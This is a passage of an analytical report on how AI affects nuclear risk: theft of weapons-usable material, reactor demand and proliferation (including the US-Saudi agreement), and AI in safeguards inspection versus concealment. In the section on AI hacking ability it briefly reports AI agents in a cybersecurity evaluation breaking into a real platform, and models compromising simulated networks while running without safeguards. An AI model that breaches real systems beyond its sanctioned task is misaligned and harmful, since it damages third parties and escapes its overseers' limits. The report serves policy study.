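Participants generally agreed that AI would help most before an attack, by gathering and combining public information. The civilian nuclear industry publishes a great deal, including licence applications, environmental assessments and evidence from court cases. Until recently, the volume and technicality of these documents gave some protection, because few people could draw useful conclusions from them unaided. A model can quickly read and connect them. Case Lackner and Kara report that this might significantly increase what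 even a less capable attacker could do, though they expect AI to speed up familiar kinds of attack rather than create new ones. The Frontier Model Forum likewise describes AI as an "accelerant", and adds that openness may have carried less risk when people had to request documents and read them by hand.

This finding has two limits. The experts were unsure how much the newest models add to older tools for sifting data, and Case Lackner and Kara stress that completing an attack on the highest-risk sites would probably still require someone to be physically there.

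The first doubt has weakened more than the second. In 2025 it was reasonable to compare a language model with a good search engine, but by late 2026 models could work by themselves for long periods and check their own conclusions. Better software does much less to reduce the need for physical presence, because a person or a machine still has to get past guards to reach the material and take it away.

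The workshops collected expert judgement and ran no experiments. Nobody measured how much a team could learn with AI compared with ordinary search tools, and the Frontier Model Forum calls its account of worrying capabilities preliminary. The interviews by Shaw and colleagues add little evidence about theft because they focused on enrichment.

### Who should respond

Case Lackner and Kara conclude that the nuclear side will have to do most of the work of reducing the risk. Sites differ widely and keep their security arrangements secret, so no AI developer can design safeguards that cover every site, and malicious users can strip the safeguards from downloadable models. This conclusion suits the AI companies that belong to the Forum, since it puts most of the burden on others, but the reasons for it are sound. A guard force also protects material whichever AI model an attacker uses, and even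 if they use none.

Developers can still help. The Frontier Model Forum suggests removing certain information from models or using classifiers to flag worrying requests, and Case Lackner and Kara want developers to stop models from reconstructing sensitive information that nobody has published. Such filters are hard to design well because the skills they would restrict are also useful for protecting any kind of infrastructure. Removing documents from training data would also do little to stop an agent that can look them up.

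The alternative is to publish less. Case Lackner and Kara think governments may need to reconsider the balance between security and openness about nuclear sites. But people who live near a plant have good reason to want its safety documents, and outsiders can find problems that the operator has missed. Secrecy also can't recover what people have already copied, so it makes more sense for new documents than for old ones, and it would be a mistake for any site to depend on it.

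### Thefts and trafficking so far

The IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database lists 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025 in which nuclear or other radioactive material was outside regulatory control, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). Of these, 359 (nearly 8%) probably involved trafficking or malicious use, 68% probably did not, and the intent behind the remaining 24% is unknown (Physics Today, 2026). The total includes 730 thefts or attempted thefts (Nuclear News, 2026).

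These numbers are weak evidence about the theft of material for bombs, because the database covers all kinds of radioactive material, much of which has ordinary uses in medicine and industry and could not produce a nuclear explosion. The database also includes events such as unauthorised disposal, and it counts the theft of a vehicle by someone who didn't know it held a radioactive instrument as one incident, the same as a case of smuggling.

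The IAEA (2025) recorded 147 incidents in 2024, in line with the historical average. Three were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use, compared with an average of about 11 a year over the whole period, although the intent was unclear in 21 others. Governments can report only what they notice, so undiscovered thefts would not appear in these figures. Nearly all the incidents on record also happened before AI models could have helped much, so the low numbers are evidence that theft has been difficult or unattractive, but not that it will remain so.

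The other main source, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *2026 NTI Nuclear Security Index* (NTI, 2026), scores countries on how well their laws, commitments and security requirements protect nuclear material. It found a sharp deterioration in Russia and the United States, which together hold 79% of the world's weapons-usable material. Russia has suspended important international cooperation and is producing more material. The US score fell by more than any country's ever has between editions, mainly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the civilian regulator, has lost some of its independence.

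Elsewhere, stockpiles are growing in several countries, mainly those that reprocess used fuel, but the world total of highly enriched uranium is slowly shrinking. Forty-seven countries have not ratified the amended treaty on protecting nuclear material, but NTI identifies 12 countries that keep improving their own security and helping others. New plants and new kinds of fuel could add to the material governments have to guard.

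The index is better at showing which governments are paying attention to security than at measuring the chance that a thief would succeed. It relies on public information and a broad set of indicators, including corruption and political stability as well as security rules, so a falling score does not show that theft has become easy. In the case of the American decline, a less independent regulator is a bad sign for long-term oversight, but most American weapons-usable material belongs to the government's weapons complex, which the commission does not regulate.

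The NTI Index's findings about staff may matter most for AI. According to NTI's *5 Data Points You Should Know from the 2026 NTI Index* (2026), insiders such as employees, contractors and guards have played a role in nearly all documented cases of nuclear theft or sabotage. Yet only 26 of the 50 countries and areas with weapons-usable material or nuclear facilities require employees to report suspicious activity.

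This weakens the argument from public information. Insiders already know their workplace, so a model that has read every published document about it may have little to add. If insiders have been involved in nearly every case, AI would mainly help with a kind of theft that has hardly ever happened, in which outsiders succeed through research. That could still be a real increase in risk, since outsiders have lacked that research. But AI could also affect the insider threat. Both workshop reports warn about more convincing deception and manipulation of staff, and the North Korean job fraud shows that AI already helps people deceive employers about their identity. Careful vetting and a workplace where people report their concerns would address that danger whether or not AI is involved.

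### The rise in AI hacking ability

The workshops took place before the largest recent advance in AI hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic, citing a leap in hacking ability, restricted its new model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. But in June Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model.

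The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests how far AI models can get when attacking simulated networks. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network. By December, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. They had no help, and the institute had not deliberately planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

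The test conditions favoured the attackers. The network was a simulation with no active defenders, the models ran without their usual safeguards, and a setup error gave them more initial access than the institute had intended. The lack of defenders matters because protecting nuclear material relies on people noticing an intrusion and responding. The test shows that models can defeat a hardened network without active defenders, but it doesn't show that they could do so unnoticed at a guarded site. The simulated network also represented an ordinary company's, whereas nuclear operators keep some critical control systems separate from outside networks.

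The evidence is not limited to simulations. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a real platform for sharing AI models. NTI cites that incident in arguing that nuclear sites need cybersecurity assessments at least once a year, which only 12 of the 50 countries and areas require. Models went from beating the institute's small network to beating its hardest one in about eight months, so even a site assessed every year could have passed its last assessment before models could beat the hardest network.

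The workshop participants worried mostly about what a model could infer from public documents. But a model that can break into a well-protected company network may also be able to obtain documents that nobody meant to publish, and publishing less would not prevent that. Case Lackner and Kara's advice on data security is therefore more urgent than it was in 2025.

Hacking could help a group steal weapons-usable material, but it cannot move the material out of a vault. Facilities also layer their protection so that if one system fails, the others still work. The group would still need people willing and able to carry out the theft in person. Such people are rare, and AI does little to increase their number.

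Defenders have access to the same models, and Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to them first. PNNL's *Artificial Intelligence for (AI) Nuclear Security* (2026), a report from a US national laboratory, finds that AI could make nuclear security operations more effective but could also bring new problems. Nuclear operators may benefit more slowly than software companies, though, because they must make sure that changing one system does not endanger another.

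### A small chance of a very large harm

The possibility of theft is the most direct challenge to the usual ranking of AI risks from armed groups, which places biological risk above nuclear. If AI made theft substantially easier, the main reason for that ranking would no longer hold for the actors AI companies worry about most. The evidence so far doesn't show that it does. AI gives a group better information, but lack of information was only one of several obstacles, and the material is still guarded. The case for ranking biological risk higher therefore remains strong.

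The comparison with chemical weapons is less certain because even a tiny increase in the chance of a nuclear explosion could outweigh a larger increase in the chance of a chemical attack. Workshops and trafficking records cannot reveal a change that small. Analysts who rank nuclear terrorism below chemical terrorism are making a reasonable judgement about guards and barriers, but they have not measured AI's effect on either.

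Governments could measure some of that effect by extending existing security exercises. NTI counts 33 countries and areas where the guards at nuclear sites hold joint exercises with police, soldiers or other outside responders. These exercises could compare planners who use AI with planners who do not. Governments could keep the details secret but tell AI developers whether the difference was large. A small difference would support the workshops' view that physical protection still works. If AI-assisted planners did much better, governments would have reason to strengthen security at the sites without waiting for developers to fix the models.

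Governments also have more immediate reasons to act. NTI reports that war or violent conflict currently affects dozens of countries with nuclear facilities, and cooperation between the two countries with most of the material has broken down. These problems probably affect the chance of theft more than AI does today, and AI would be most useful to a thief where they have already weakened security.

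## Does the expansion of nuclear power bring more states close to a bomb?

AI could also contribute to proliferation without anyone asking a model for help. AI data centres increase demand for electricity, and their owners want some of it to come from reactors. That demand could support new reactors, which could in turn support new enrichment or reprocessing plants. Plants that make reactor fuel can also make material for weapons, so building them would increase nuclear latency and make breakout more likely. The increase in electricity demand is well documented. The later steps are weak for most countries, because AI accounts for little reactor construction outside states that already have nuclear weapons, and most countries that buy reactors also buy the fuel instead of making it. These steps are much stronger for a government that wants fuel plants anyway and has a motive to misuse them.

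David D'Amato makes the argument most directly in *AI and Nuclear Proliferation*, an opinion essay in CounterPunch. D'Amato thinks enthusiasm for AI gives governments "the perfect cover" to build enrichment and reprocessing plants while claiming only to be keeping up with the technology, but names no government that has done this. In *Emerging Technologies and New Voices in Nuclear Debates*, Kosal (2026) calls the connection between new investment in nuclear energy and proliferation "largely unexplored", but is referring to investment made in response to climate change, not AI.

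### How much of the building does AI explain?

The International Energy Agency expects the world's data centres to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030 under governments' stated policies (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, November 2026), up from about 485 in 2025 (Enlit World, *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*, 2026). AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase, or nearly 390 terawatt-hours a year. A large reactor generates about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so supplying all of AI's growth would take about 50 of them.

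New reactors will supply little of that growth by 2030, because they usually take too long to plan and build. Technology companies have started with existing reactors. In 2024, for example, Microsoft agreed to buy the output of a closed reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania that its owner planned to restart.

AI could matter more by mid-century. At the COP28 climate conference in 2023, the United States and other governments pledged to triple the world's nuclear capacity by 2050, which means adding the equivalent of about 800 large reactors. If AI's electricity demand grows by the same amount every five years until then, and new reactors supply between a fifth and a half of that growth, AI would account for about 50 to 120 reactors, or 6% to 15% of the pledged expansion. This is a rough estimate, and the pledge is probably too ambitious. If governments built only half of what they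 promised but AI still needed the same number of reactors, its share would double.

AI explains much less of the reactor construction that matters for proliferation. In recent years some 60 to 70 reactors have been under construction at a time, about half of them in China. Countries building their first power reactors include Bangladesh, Turkey and Egypt, which started construction in 2017, 2018 and 2022. All three started before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 set off the current AI boom, and they had ordered the reactors years earlier. Most of the growth in AI data centres is in the United States and China, which already have nuclear weapons, so new reactors there cannot create another nuclear-armed state.

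AI could even slow the newcomers down. *Saudi nuclear deal squeezes US and EU data centre power supply* (2026), an article in the trade publication Capacity, describes Saudi Arabia as a new competitor with data centre operators for reactors, fuel and engineers. If all three are in limited supply, American technology companies that can pay more may get them before a poorer country does.

Over a longer period the effect could reverse, because a company that builds many reactors of one design should learn to build them more cheaply. AI may also help directly. D'Amato quotes a US Department of Energy report that proposes using AI to design, license, build and operate reactors at least twice as fast, and to cut operating costs by more than half. These are only goals, but cheaper reactors would be easier for newcomers to afford, with or without data centres.

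### Power reactors and fuel plants

A country that buys a power reactor gains trained engineers, a nuclear regulator and experience of handling nuclear material, but not a way to make fissile material for weapons. The supplier normally delivers the fuel ready to use, and the buyer cannot extract the plutonium from used fuel without reprocessing it.

A country can use nuclear power without having the enrichment or reprocessing plants that could make material for a bomb. The United Arab Emirates is the usual example. Its Barakah plant provides about a fifth of the country's electricity, according to the energy news service Argus Media, but in 2009 the country promised the United States that it would neither enrich uranium nor reprocess fuel. About 30 countries operate power reactors, and fewer than half of them have enrichment or reprocessing plants. Countries can also build nuclear weapons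 without commercial nuclear power, as Israel and North Korea have done.

Fuel plants bring a state much closer to a weapon. Enrichment is the greater worry because centrifuges can fit into small or underground sites, whereas reactors that produce plutonium are hard to hide. For AI-driven growth in nuclear power to bring more states close to a bomb, it would therefore have to lead to more countries having fuel plants, not just reactors.

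Economics mostly discourages states with nuclear power from enriching their own uranium, which would bring them closer to a bomb. *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard* (Menton, 2026) points out that most states have concluded that buying enriched uranium is cheaper than producing it and makes other governments less suspicious. Suppliers also want to keep selling fuel. Russia's state company Rosatom prefers contracts that cover a reactor's whole life, so it has a reason not to help customers make their own fuel. A larger nuclear industry may then mean more business for countries that already enrich uranium.

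The best argument for the link is that the fuel market could become unreliable. The United States already struggles to produce enough enriched uranium for its own reactors, and US law will soon end imports from Russia. If AI adds to demand while supply is tight, a government that wants a domestic enrichment plant can argue more convincingly that it needs one to secure its electricity supply. Such a plant would still be expensive for a country with two reactors, but governments often pay extra for security of supply, and outsiders would find it hard to tell that motive from an interest in weapons.

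The clearest response to the shortage so far has been in the United States, which already has nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the company General Matter applied for a licence to build an enrichment plant in Kentucky, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News October 1, 2026* (2026). The plant would not make the United States any more capable of building a bomb, and by selling fuel abroad it could weaken other countries' excuse for building their own enrichment plants.

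### Fuel enriched above the usual level

General Matter also plans to apply in 2027 to produce high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which is enriched to between 5% and 20%. Today's power reactors mostly use uranium enriched to less than 5%, but many newer designs, including some small modular reactors, need HALEU. By international convention, uranium enriched to less than 20% counts as low-enriched.

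Critics object that the category includes materials that differ greatly in how close they are to weapons grade. *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (Arms Control Association, 2026) explains that uranium at 20% has already been through most of the enrichment work that weapons-grade material requires. A state with a stock of HALEU and an enrichment plant would therefore have less work left to do. *The weapons potential of high-assay low-enriched uranium* (Kemp and four colleagues, *Science*, 2024) questions whether the 20% line is safe for a fuel that industry would use in commercial amounts, and urges governments to consider a lower limit.

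Supporters of the newer reactors can reply that HALEU is no shortcut to a bomb for a buyer without an enrichment plant, and that many of the designs use sealed systems that make the material hard to reach. Kosal accepts that such features often make advanced reactors more resistant to proliferation, but notes that some designs make the nuclear material harder to account for. The dispute is therefore partly about who makes the fuel, because shipping finished HALEU fuel to a country without an enrichment plant is much less dangerous than helping that country produce it.

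AI probably has more influence on new reactor designs than on conventional reactors, because technology companies are among the first customers for the new designs. In 2024, Google and Amazon backed developers of reactors that use HALEU. If those projects succeed, the fuel could become routinely traded, and more countries might ask to make it. That is some way off. Kosal notes that the first attempt to deploy a small modular reactor in the United States collapsed because costs rose and too few customers signed up.

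### What the United States and Saudi Arabia signed

The most important recent case is a civil nuclear cooperation agreement between the United States and Saudi Arabia. Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, signed it on 20 July 2026, and the Saudi energy minister signed it two days later. It is known as a 123 agreement, after the section of US law that governs such deals. It would run for 30 years and provides for Westinghouse AP1000 reactors, a project worth tens of billions of dollars.

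President Trump sent the U.S.-Saudi nuclear agreement to Congress in August. In early December, two Democratic senators expected a vote within days on blocking it but were unlikely to win majorities in both houses, according to The Express Tribune's *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026). *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, predicts that the agreement will take effect later in December, though the Democrats who take control of Congress in January could make it hard to carry out.

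The agreement commits the two governments to a two-year joint study of enrichment, after which they may agree in writing to go ahead with an enrichment plant for Saudi Arabia. A plant using American technology could enrich uranium to no more than 5%, although the governments could raise the limit to 20% after a further study. The Arms Control Association cites press reports that the United States might build and run the plant as a "black box", keeping the centrifuge technology from Saudi staff. The Wall Street Journal reported that if the study recommended against a plant, Saudi Arabia could pursue enrichment alone or with another supplier after ten years. Two confidential letters accompany the agreement and may settle some of these questions, so outsiders cannot be sure of the full terms.

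American officials have played down the possibility. Trump wrote that "there will be no enrichment of material", and Wright saw no reason to bring enrichment to a country that does not yet have a reactor. Menton notes that nothing in the public text obliges the United States to supply the technology. Menton also finds it hard to imagine the study concluding that a Saudi plant makes sense, which would make the study mainly a way to postpone an argument.

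The Arms Control Association's *Why the U.S. Senate Should Reject the Proposed U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) is more pessimistic. The United States has never provided enrichment technology to a state without nuclear weapons. Even a black box could leak information, and Saudi Arabia might seize the plant if relations broke down. Inspectors would also have less access than the Additional Protocol gives them. A leak would matter less if Kemp is right that most countries could design a basic centrifuge anyway, but Saudi Arabia has little nuclear experience and may belong to the minority that would need help.

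Defenders of the deal argue that refusing could be worse. JINSA, which opposes the deal, reports in *Trump Risks Aiding and Abetting a Nuclear Arms Race* that the specialist Albright thinks American leverage over Saudi enrichment may be the least bad outcome, since the Saudis might otherwise turn to a partner such as Pakistan. The Arms Control Association doubts that Russia or China would step in, because neither has supplied Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology so far and both profit from selling fuel. That is a good argument about Russia and China, but it doesn't address Pakistan.

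Other countries may now ask for the same terms as Saudi Arabia. The Emirates can seek a revision of their agreement if the United States gives a neighbour a better deal, and Washington has already signalled that it is open to enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. CFR's *The Saudi Nuclear Deal Would Set a Dangerous New Proliferation Precedent* adds that the next buyer may expect similar treatment. The precedent could matter more than the Saudi plant, which may never be built. But the old standard was less strict than critics imply. Of the 26 US nuclear cooperation agreements now in force, only those with the Emirates and Taiwan rule out both enrichment and reprocessing, yet most of the other partners still buy their fuel rather than make it.

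### Did AI influence the Saudi deal?

There is some evidence that AI played a part. The two governments signed a memorandum on AI when they announced a framework for nuclear cooperation in November 2025 (The Deep Dive, 2025). Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, was planning data centres that would use several gigawatts. Argus Media lists AI and data centres among the industries that Saudi Arabia wants to develop as its demand for electricity rises.

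Saudi Arabia's nuclear plans are much older than the AI boom, however. In 2011 it announced that it would build 16 reactors over 20 years, though it later scaled this back. As MEED's *Saudi Arabia and US sign nuclear energy agreement* explains, nuclear power would free more oil for export and help supply a growing population, industry and desalination plants. Saudi interest in enrichment also predates the AI boom, since a disagreement over it held up talks with Washington for more than a decade. The Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) cites American exports and jobs, security, and Saudi energy needs, but does not mention AI.

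The size of the project supports the same conclusion. Saudi Arabia's two planned reactors near the Emirati border would have half of Barakah's capacity. Argus Media estimates that a plant the size of Barakah would meet about 7% of Saudi demand, so the two reactors would meet 3% or 4%. A few very large data centres could use all of that, which would give the government a new justification for reactors it already wanted. Senator Ed Markey, one of the two who want to block the deal, thinks the programme isn't about electricity, because the country has plenty of oil, gas, wind and sun. That goes too far, since the Emirates also had oil, gas and sun and built Barakah without seeking a bomb. But AI did not create the Saudi programme, and nothing public suggests that the government would have dropped its demand for enrichment without AI.

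### From latency to a weapon

Saudi leaders have been unusually open about when they would want a bomb. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman told CBS in 2018 that Saudi Arabia would follow "as soon as possible" if Iran developed one, and in 2023 he told Fox News much the same, according to ThePrint. The kingdom has no means of producing fissile material, and there is no evidence that it has broken its treaty obligations. An enrichment plant would therefore remove a real barrier for a state with a possible motive to build a bomb.

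Most states that could build a bomb have little wish to do so. Political scientists disagree about how often civilian nuclear technology leads to weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) found that countries that had received peaceful nuclear assistance were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they faced a military threat. Fuhrmann reasoned that civilian help trains people and supplies equipment, which makes a bomb look cheaper and easier to leaders who later feel threatened.

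Nicholas Miller found in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely than others to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. He accepted that these programmes add to technical capacity, but argued that they also attract attention, which makes a secret weapons effort easier to discover, and that they make sanctions more damaging to countries that depend on imported fuel and parts.

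The two findings can be reconciled, because Fuhrmann studied many kinds of assistance and Miller studied power programmes. Help with research reactors or fuel technology could raise the risk even if ordinary power stations do not. Countries also choose whether to seek nuclear technology, which complicates both findings. A government may ask for civilian help because it already wants the option of a bomb, and the help would then seem to have caused that ambition. For the AI argument, Miller's work suggests that extra power reactors do little harm, while Fuhrmann's suggests that agreements that go beyond power reactors could raise the risk.

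Fuhrmann's later book, *Influence without Arms* (2024), examines what states gain from being able to build nuclear weapons without doing so. Japan, Germany and Brazil have this ability, known as nuclear latency, and their rivals and allies know it. Fuhrmann finds that latency can deter enemies and increase a country's influence, which gives states a reason to acquire it and also a reason to go no further. But it can also provoke conflict and arms races, particularly when other governments doubt that the country will refrain from building a bomb.

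The roughly ten advanced states that Allison and Herzog count are evidence that security and politics decide who builds a bomb. If capability were enough, some of them would have had nuclear weapons decades ago. A government that trusts an ally to protect it, trades heavily and would face public anger at home for building a bomb has little reason to do so, however good its engineers are.

Their restraint shows that abstaining is possible and common, but not that latency is harmless. Suppose ten states had each been capable of building a bomb for 30 years, making 300 years of abstention in total. Even if each state had a 0.5% chance of building one in any year, there would be about a 22% chance that none of them did. At that rate, a new latent state would have about a 5% chance of building a bomb over a decade. The count of abstaining states also leaves out countries that became capable and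 did build weapons, such as India, Pakistan and South Africa.

### Is latency more dangerous now?

Events in 2025 and 2026 have affected the motives for this restraint. Iran spent years close to being able to build a nuclear weapon without building one, and Israel and the United States bombed it anyway. By October 2026 a second war with Iran was in its seventh month. Attempts to destroy the nuclear programme or force Iran to negotiate it away have not succeeded, according to Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

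Other governments could draw opposite lessons from this. One is that enrichment invites attack, so it is better to buy fuel. Menton notes that a Saudi enrichment plant might face retaliation from Iran, and Yemen's Houthi movement has already attacked Saudi infrastructure. The other lesson is that being nearly able to build a bomb offers no protection, so a threatened state should finish one quickly and in secret. The Atlantic Council's *With a Saudi deal, the US begins ‘Plan C’ for nonproliferation* leans toward the second, predicting that many of the neighbours Iran attacked this year will conclude that they would benefit from their own deterrent. Few of them can enrich uranium today, so the first lesson is probably more practical for now, but a state that already had an enrichment plant could follow either.

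Doubts about American protection matter most for countries that already have the technical capability. Japan's defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, has repeatedly urged the government to debate acquiring nuclear weapons because of the threat from China. Japan has had enrichment and reprocessing technology for decades, so the recent change is mainly political. *The US-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, by the law firm Steptoe, describes a similar shift in Poland and Germany, where leaders have openly discussed nuclear deterrence, and predicts that falling confidence in the United States will lead more states to seek latency. Discussing nuclear weapons is still a long way from starting a programme, and allies have alternatives. In March 2026 President Macron announced that France would enlarge its nuclear arsenal, partly to make other European countries more secure, which may weaken the case for a Polish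 or German bomb.

The failed NPT review conference of 2026 is a weaker reason for alarm, because no wave of withdrawals followed the two earlier failures and the treaty's obligations still apply. Repeated failure does make it harder to agree on stricter rules for fuel plants, which would be useful if more countries start asking for such plants. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, also expired in February 2026, which may strengthen the old complaint that the nuclear powers ask others for restraint they do not show themselves.

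Another latent state is probably more dangerous now than it would have been 20 years ago, mainly because fewer governments feel safe relying on other countries. AI's electricity demand has little to do with that. The demand does raise nuclear risk without raising biological or chemical risk, but the effect is too small to change how the three are usually ranked. AI may account for only about a tenth of new reactors, most of those will be in countries that already have nuclear weapons, and few of the remaining buyers will want fuel plants.

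The risk that new reactors bring more states close to a bomb deserves more study, partly because AI companies can't reduce it by changing their models. The governments that sell reactors have more influence, because they can guarantee fuel to their customers and refuse to sell enrichment technology. That would make a new reactor much less worrying, whether it powers a data centre or a desalination plant.

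## Will AI help those who hide programmes more than those who look for them?

A government that could make its own fissile material still has to consider whether anyone would notice. AI could make a secret programme easier to hide or easier to find. So far it has saved inspectors a lot of time at known sites but has done much less to reveal unknown ones. In a model by Allison and Herzog, concealment overtakes detection after about six years if AI improves slowly and after about one year if it improves quickly. Heavy investment in detection prevents this for a decade in the slow case but delays it by only a few months in the fast one. The model is useful for thinking about timing, but its results depend mostly on when Allison and Herzog assume concealment will overtake detection.

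### What AI offers inspectors

The IAEA collects far more information than its staff can easily review. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also maintained almost 1,400 surveillance cameras, acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, collected nearly 1,000 samples and verified more than 24,000 seals.

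AI has helped inspectors most clearly in reviewing camera footage. Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, is introducing a tool that picks out moments when something relevant may have happened. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, developed the tool and reports in *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) that it cut the number of events inspectors had to review closely from 700 to 11 in one six-month period.

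No ready-made model recognises the equipment at nuclear sites, and what inspectors need to look for varies by facility. The tool described in *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a separate model for each camera and area of interest. It combines a general vision model with a small classifier, and selects images for people to label so that they need to label fewer. Several of the paper's authors work at the IAEA.

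The Joint Research Centre says the tool still spots everything that matters, and inspectors tested it at length before using it. But real diversions of nuclear material are so rare that there can be few recordings of them to test it on. The tests are therefore better evidence that the tool recognises ordinary movements of equipment than that it would catch someone trying to deceive it.

A secret plant has no IAEA cameras, so finding one depends on other evidence. The IAEA already uses AI to analyse satellite images and scientific publications when it checks whether a state has declared everything, according to *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, from the US Oak Ridge National Laboratory. AI may be most useful for combining such sources. A warehouse that looks ordinary in satellite images may look suspicious to an analyst who also knows who works there and what they have ordered.

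Searching for unknown sites produces many false alarms. Suppose, hypothetically, that a country has a million industrial buildings and one of them is a secret enrichment plant. A tool that wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the other buildings would produce about 1,000 false leads. Checking each lead with one new satellite image would require more than a third as many images as the IAEA acquired worldwide in 2025. Analysts would need other evidence to narrow the list, and inspectors would then need permission to visit.

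AI will probably help more with finding secret reactors than with finding secret centrifuge plants, because reactors are larger and harder to disguise. Satellites with thermal sensors can sometimes detect the heat from either, but Allison and Herzog note that deliberate concealment makes automatic detection difficult. Researchers are also developing detectors for antineutrinos, particles that reactors emit in huge numbers. These detectors would not reveal an enrichment plant, but Schiff and Ashtakala (2026) write in *The NPT can’t ignore emerging technologies anymore* that they could reveal an undeclared reactor.

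Machine learning also helps the organisation preparing to monitor the nuclear test ban treaty distinguish explosions from earthquakes. This is valuable, but it detects a weapon only after a state has built and tested it.

### Why inspectors adopt AI slowly

The IAEA wants to use AI more widely, and its safeguards department has started an initiative called SGAi to find and implement uses for it. But according to the IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026), the regular budget pays for core work such as inspections, while new capabilities depend heavily on voluntary contributions. The 17 capabilities for which the department most needs outside support include AI tools for analysis and the ability to use new kinds of satellite data, including radar and thermal images.

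The department has technical problems as well as financial ones. It is still building a platform to combine data from different sources, and AI cannot easily compare records in separate systems. Some of its work takes place on a secure network with no outside connection, so analysts there cannot send documents to a commercial model on its developer's servers. They need a model that runs inside the agency, and someone has to maintain it.

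The agency also has to trust the results. In January 2025 it invited 30 outside experts to discuss AI. The IAEA's *Emerging Technologies Workshop* report concluded that AI was already useful for sorting public information and reviewing footage, but could not replace analysts or recommend conclusions about a state. Language models sometimes give plausible but false answers, and how they reached a result can be hard to trace. AI systems have improved since then, but the agency still needs evidence that other governments can examine, because it may have to accuse a government of breaking a treaty.

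Global Security Review's *Navigating the AI and Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that states have been reluctant to let the IAEA use public data or algorithms whose results cannot be explained. Governments with something to hide have reason to object, but so do innocent ones that fear a false accusation. AI also makes it easier to fake evidence, including satellite images. In January 2026 Schiff and Ashtakala found that many of the IAEA's AI projects were still at an early stage and that the agency was struggling to expand beyond pilots.

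A state hiding a programme faces few of these delays, which is the best reason to think that AI will favour concealment for a while. But the advantage is easy to exaggerate, because secret programmes also have cautious officials and poor records, and a mistake by an AI model could expose the whole effort. National intelligence agencies also have more money than the IAEA and can probably adopt AI faster.

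### The limits of analysis without access

Analysis can do little when inspectors are shut out, as they have been in Iran. The IAEA stopped all its verification work on the ground there in February 2026, its director general, Rafael Grossi, told its board in June (IAEA (2026)). By mid-September inspectors had made only one visit in more than six months, to the Bushehr power plant, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, küresel nükleer silahlanmaya karşı uyarıda bulundu*.

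In June a diplomatic source said the IAEA's satellite images had shown no activity at Iran's key nuclear sites since the war began, according to Space War's *UN nuclear watchdog raises 'proliferation' fears over Iran sites*. But by then the agency no longer knew how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was, CFJC Today's *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* reported. A better AI model could search the images faster, but it couldn't measure material inside a closed building.

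Inspectors can lack access even where relations are good. The proposed US agreement with Saudi Arabia would allow inspections at as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared sites, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*. If AI pointed to a suspicious building elsewhere, inspectors might have no right to enter it.

### Secret programmes found since 1991

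Allison and Herzog count four clear cases since 1991 in which other countries uncovered secret nuclear work that went beyond basic research. Iraq's programme became known after the country lost the 1991 Gulf War. Iran's undeclared enrichment and heavy water plants became public in 2002. Israel destroyed Syria's secret reactor in 2007. The fourth case is North Korea's programme, which it restarted after a freeze from 1994 to 2002.

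The four cases do not include Libya, whose purchases from the Khan network also came to light in this period. Adding Libya would make five cases in 34 years, or about one every seven years.

Large-scale data analysis seems to have played a fairly small part in these discoveries. War exposed Iraq's programme, while agents inside a smuggling network exposed Libya's. AI might have helped analysts notice the Syrian reactor or Iran's purchases sooner, but it would not have replaced the informants or given inspectors access to Iraq.

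Discovery can also come late. Inspectors visited Iraq's declared sites for years without finding most of its secret programme. North Korea built weapons even though other governments knew what it was doing. In August 2026, 19 years after the Israeli strike, nuclear material from a secret Syrian site had yet to be removed, according to an Axios report carried in Arab News (2026).

These cases are weak evidence of how often detection succeeds, because nobody can count the programmes that remain secret. But they do suggest that most large programmes eventually leak, because they involve so many people and purchases. AI could make such leaks less likely if it let a state run a programme with far fewer people and purchases.

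### Allison and Herzog's model

Allison and Herzog score concealment and detection separately and follow both scores for ten years from 2025. Concealment starts at 20 and detection at 50, because most specialists think detection has a clear advantage today. The units have no physical meaning. The important quantity is the gap, concealment minus detection, which starts at −30.

Concealment follows an S-curve. It rises quickly at first and then levels off at a ceiling of 120, which stands for the limits set by physics and materials. The formula for the score after *t* years is

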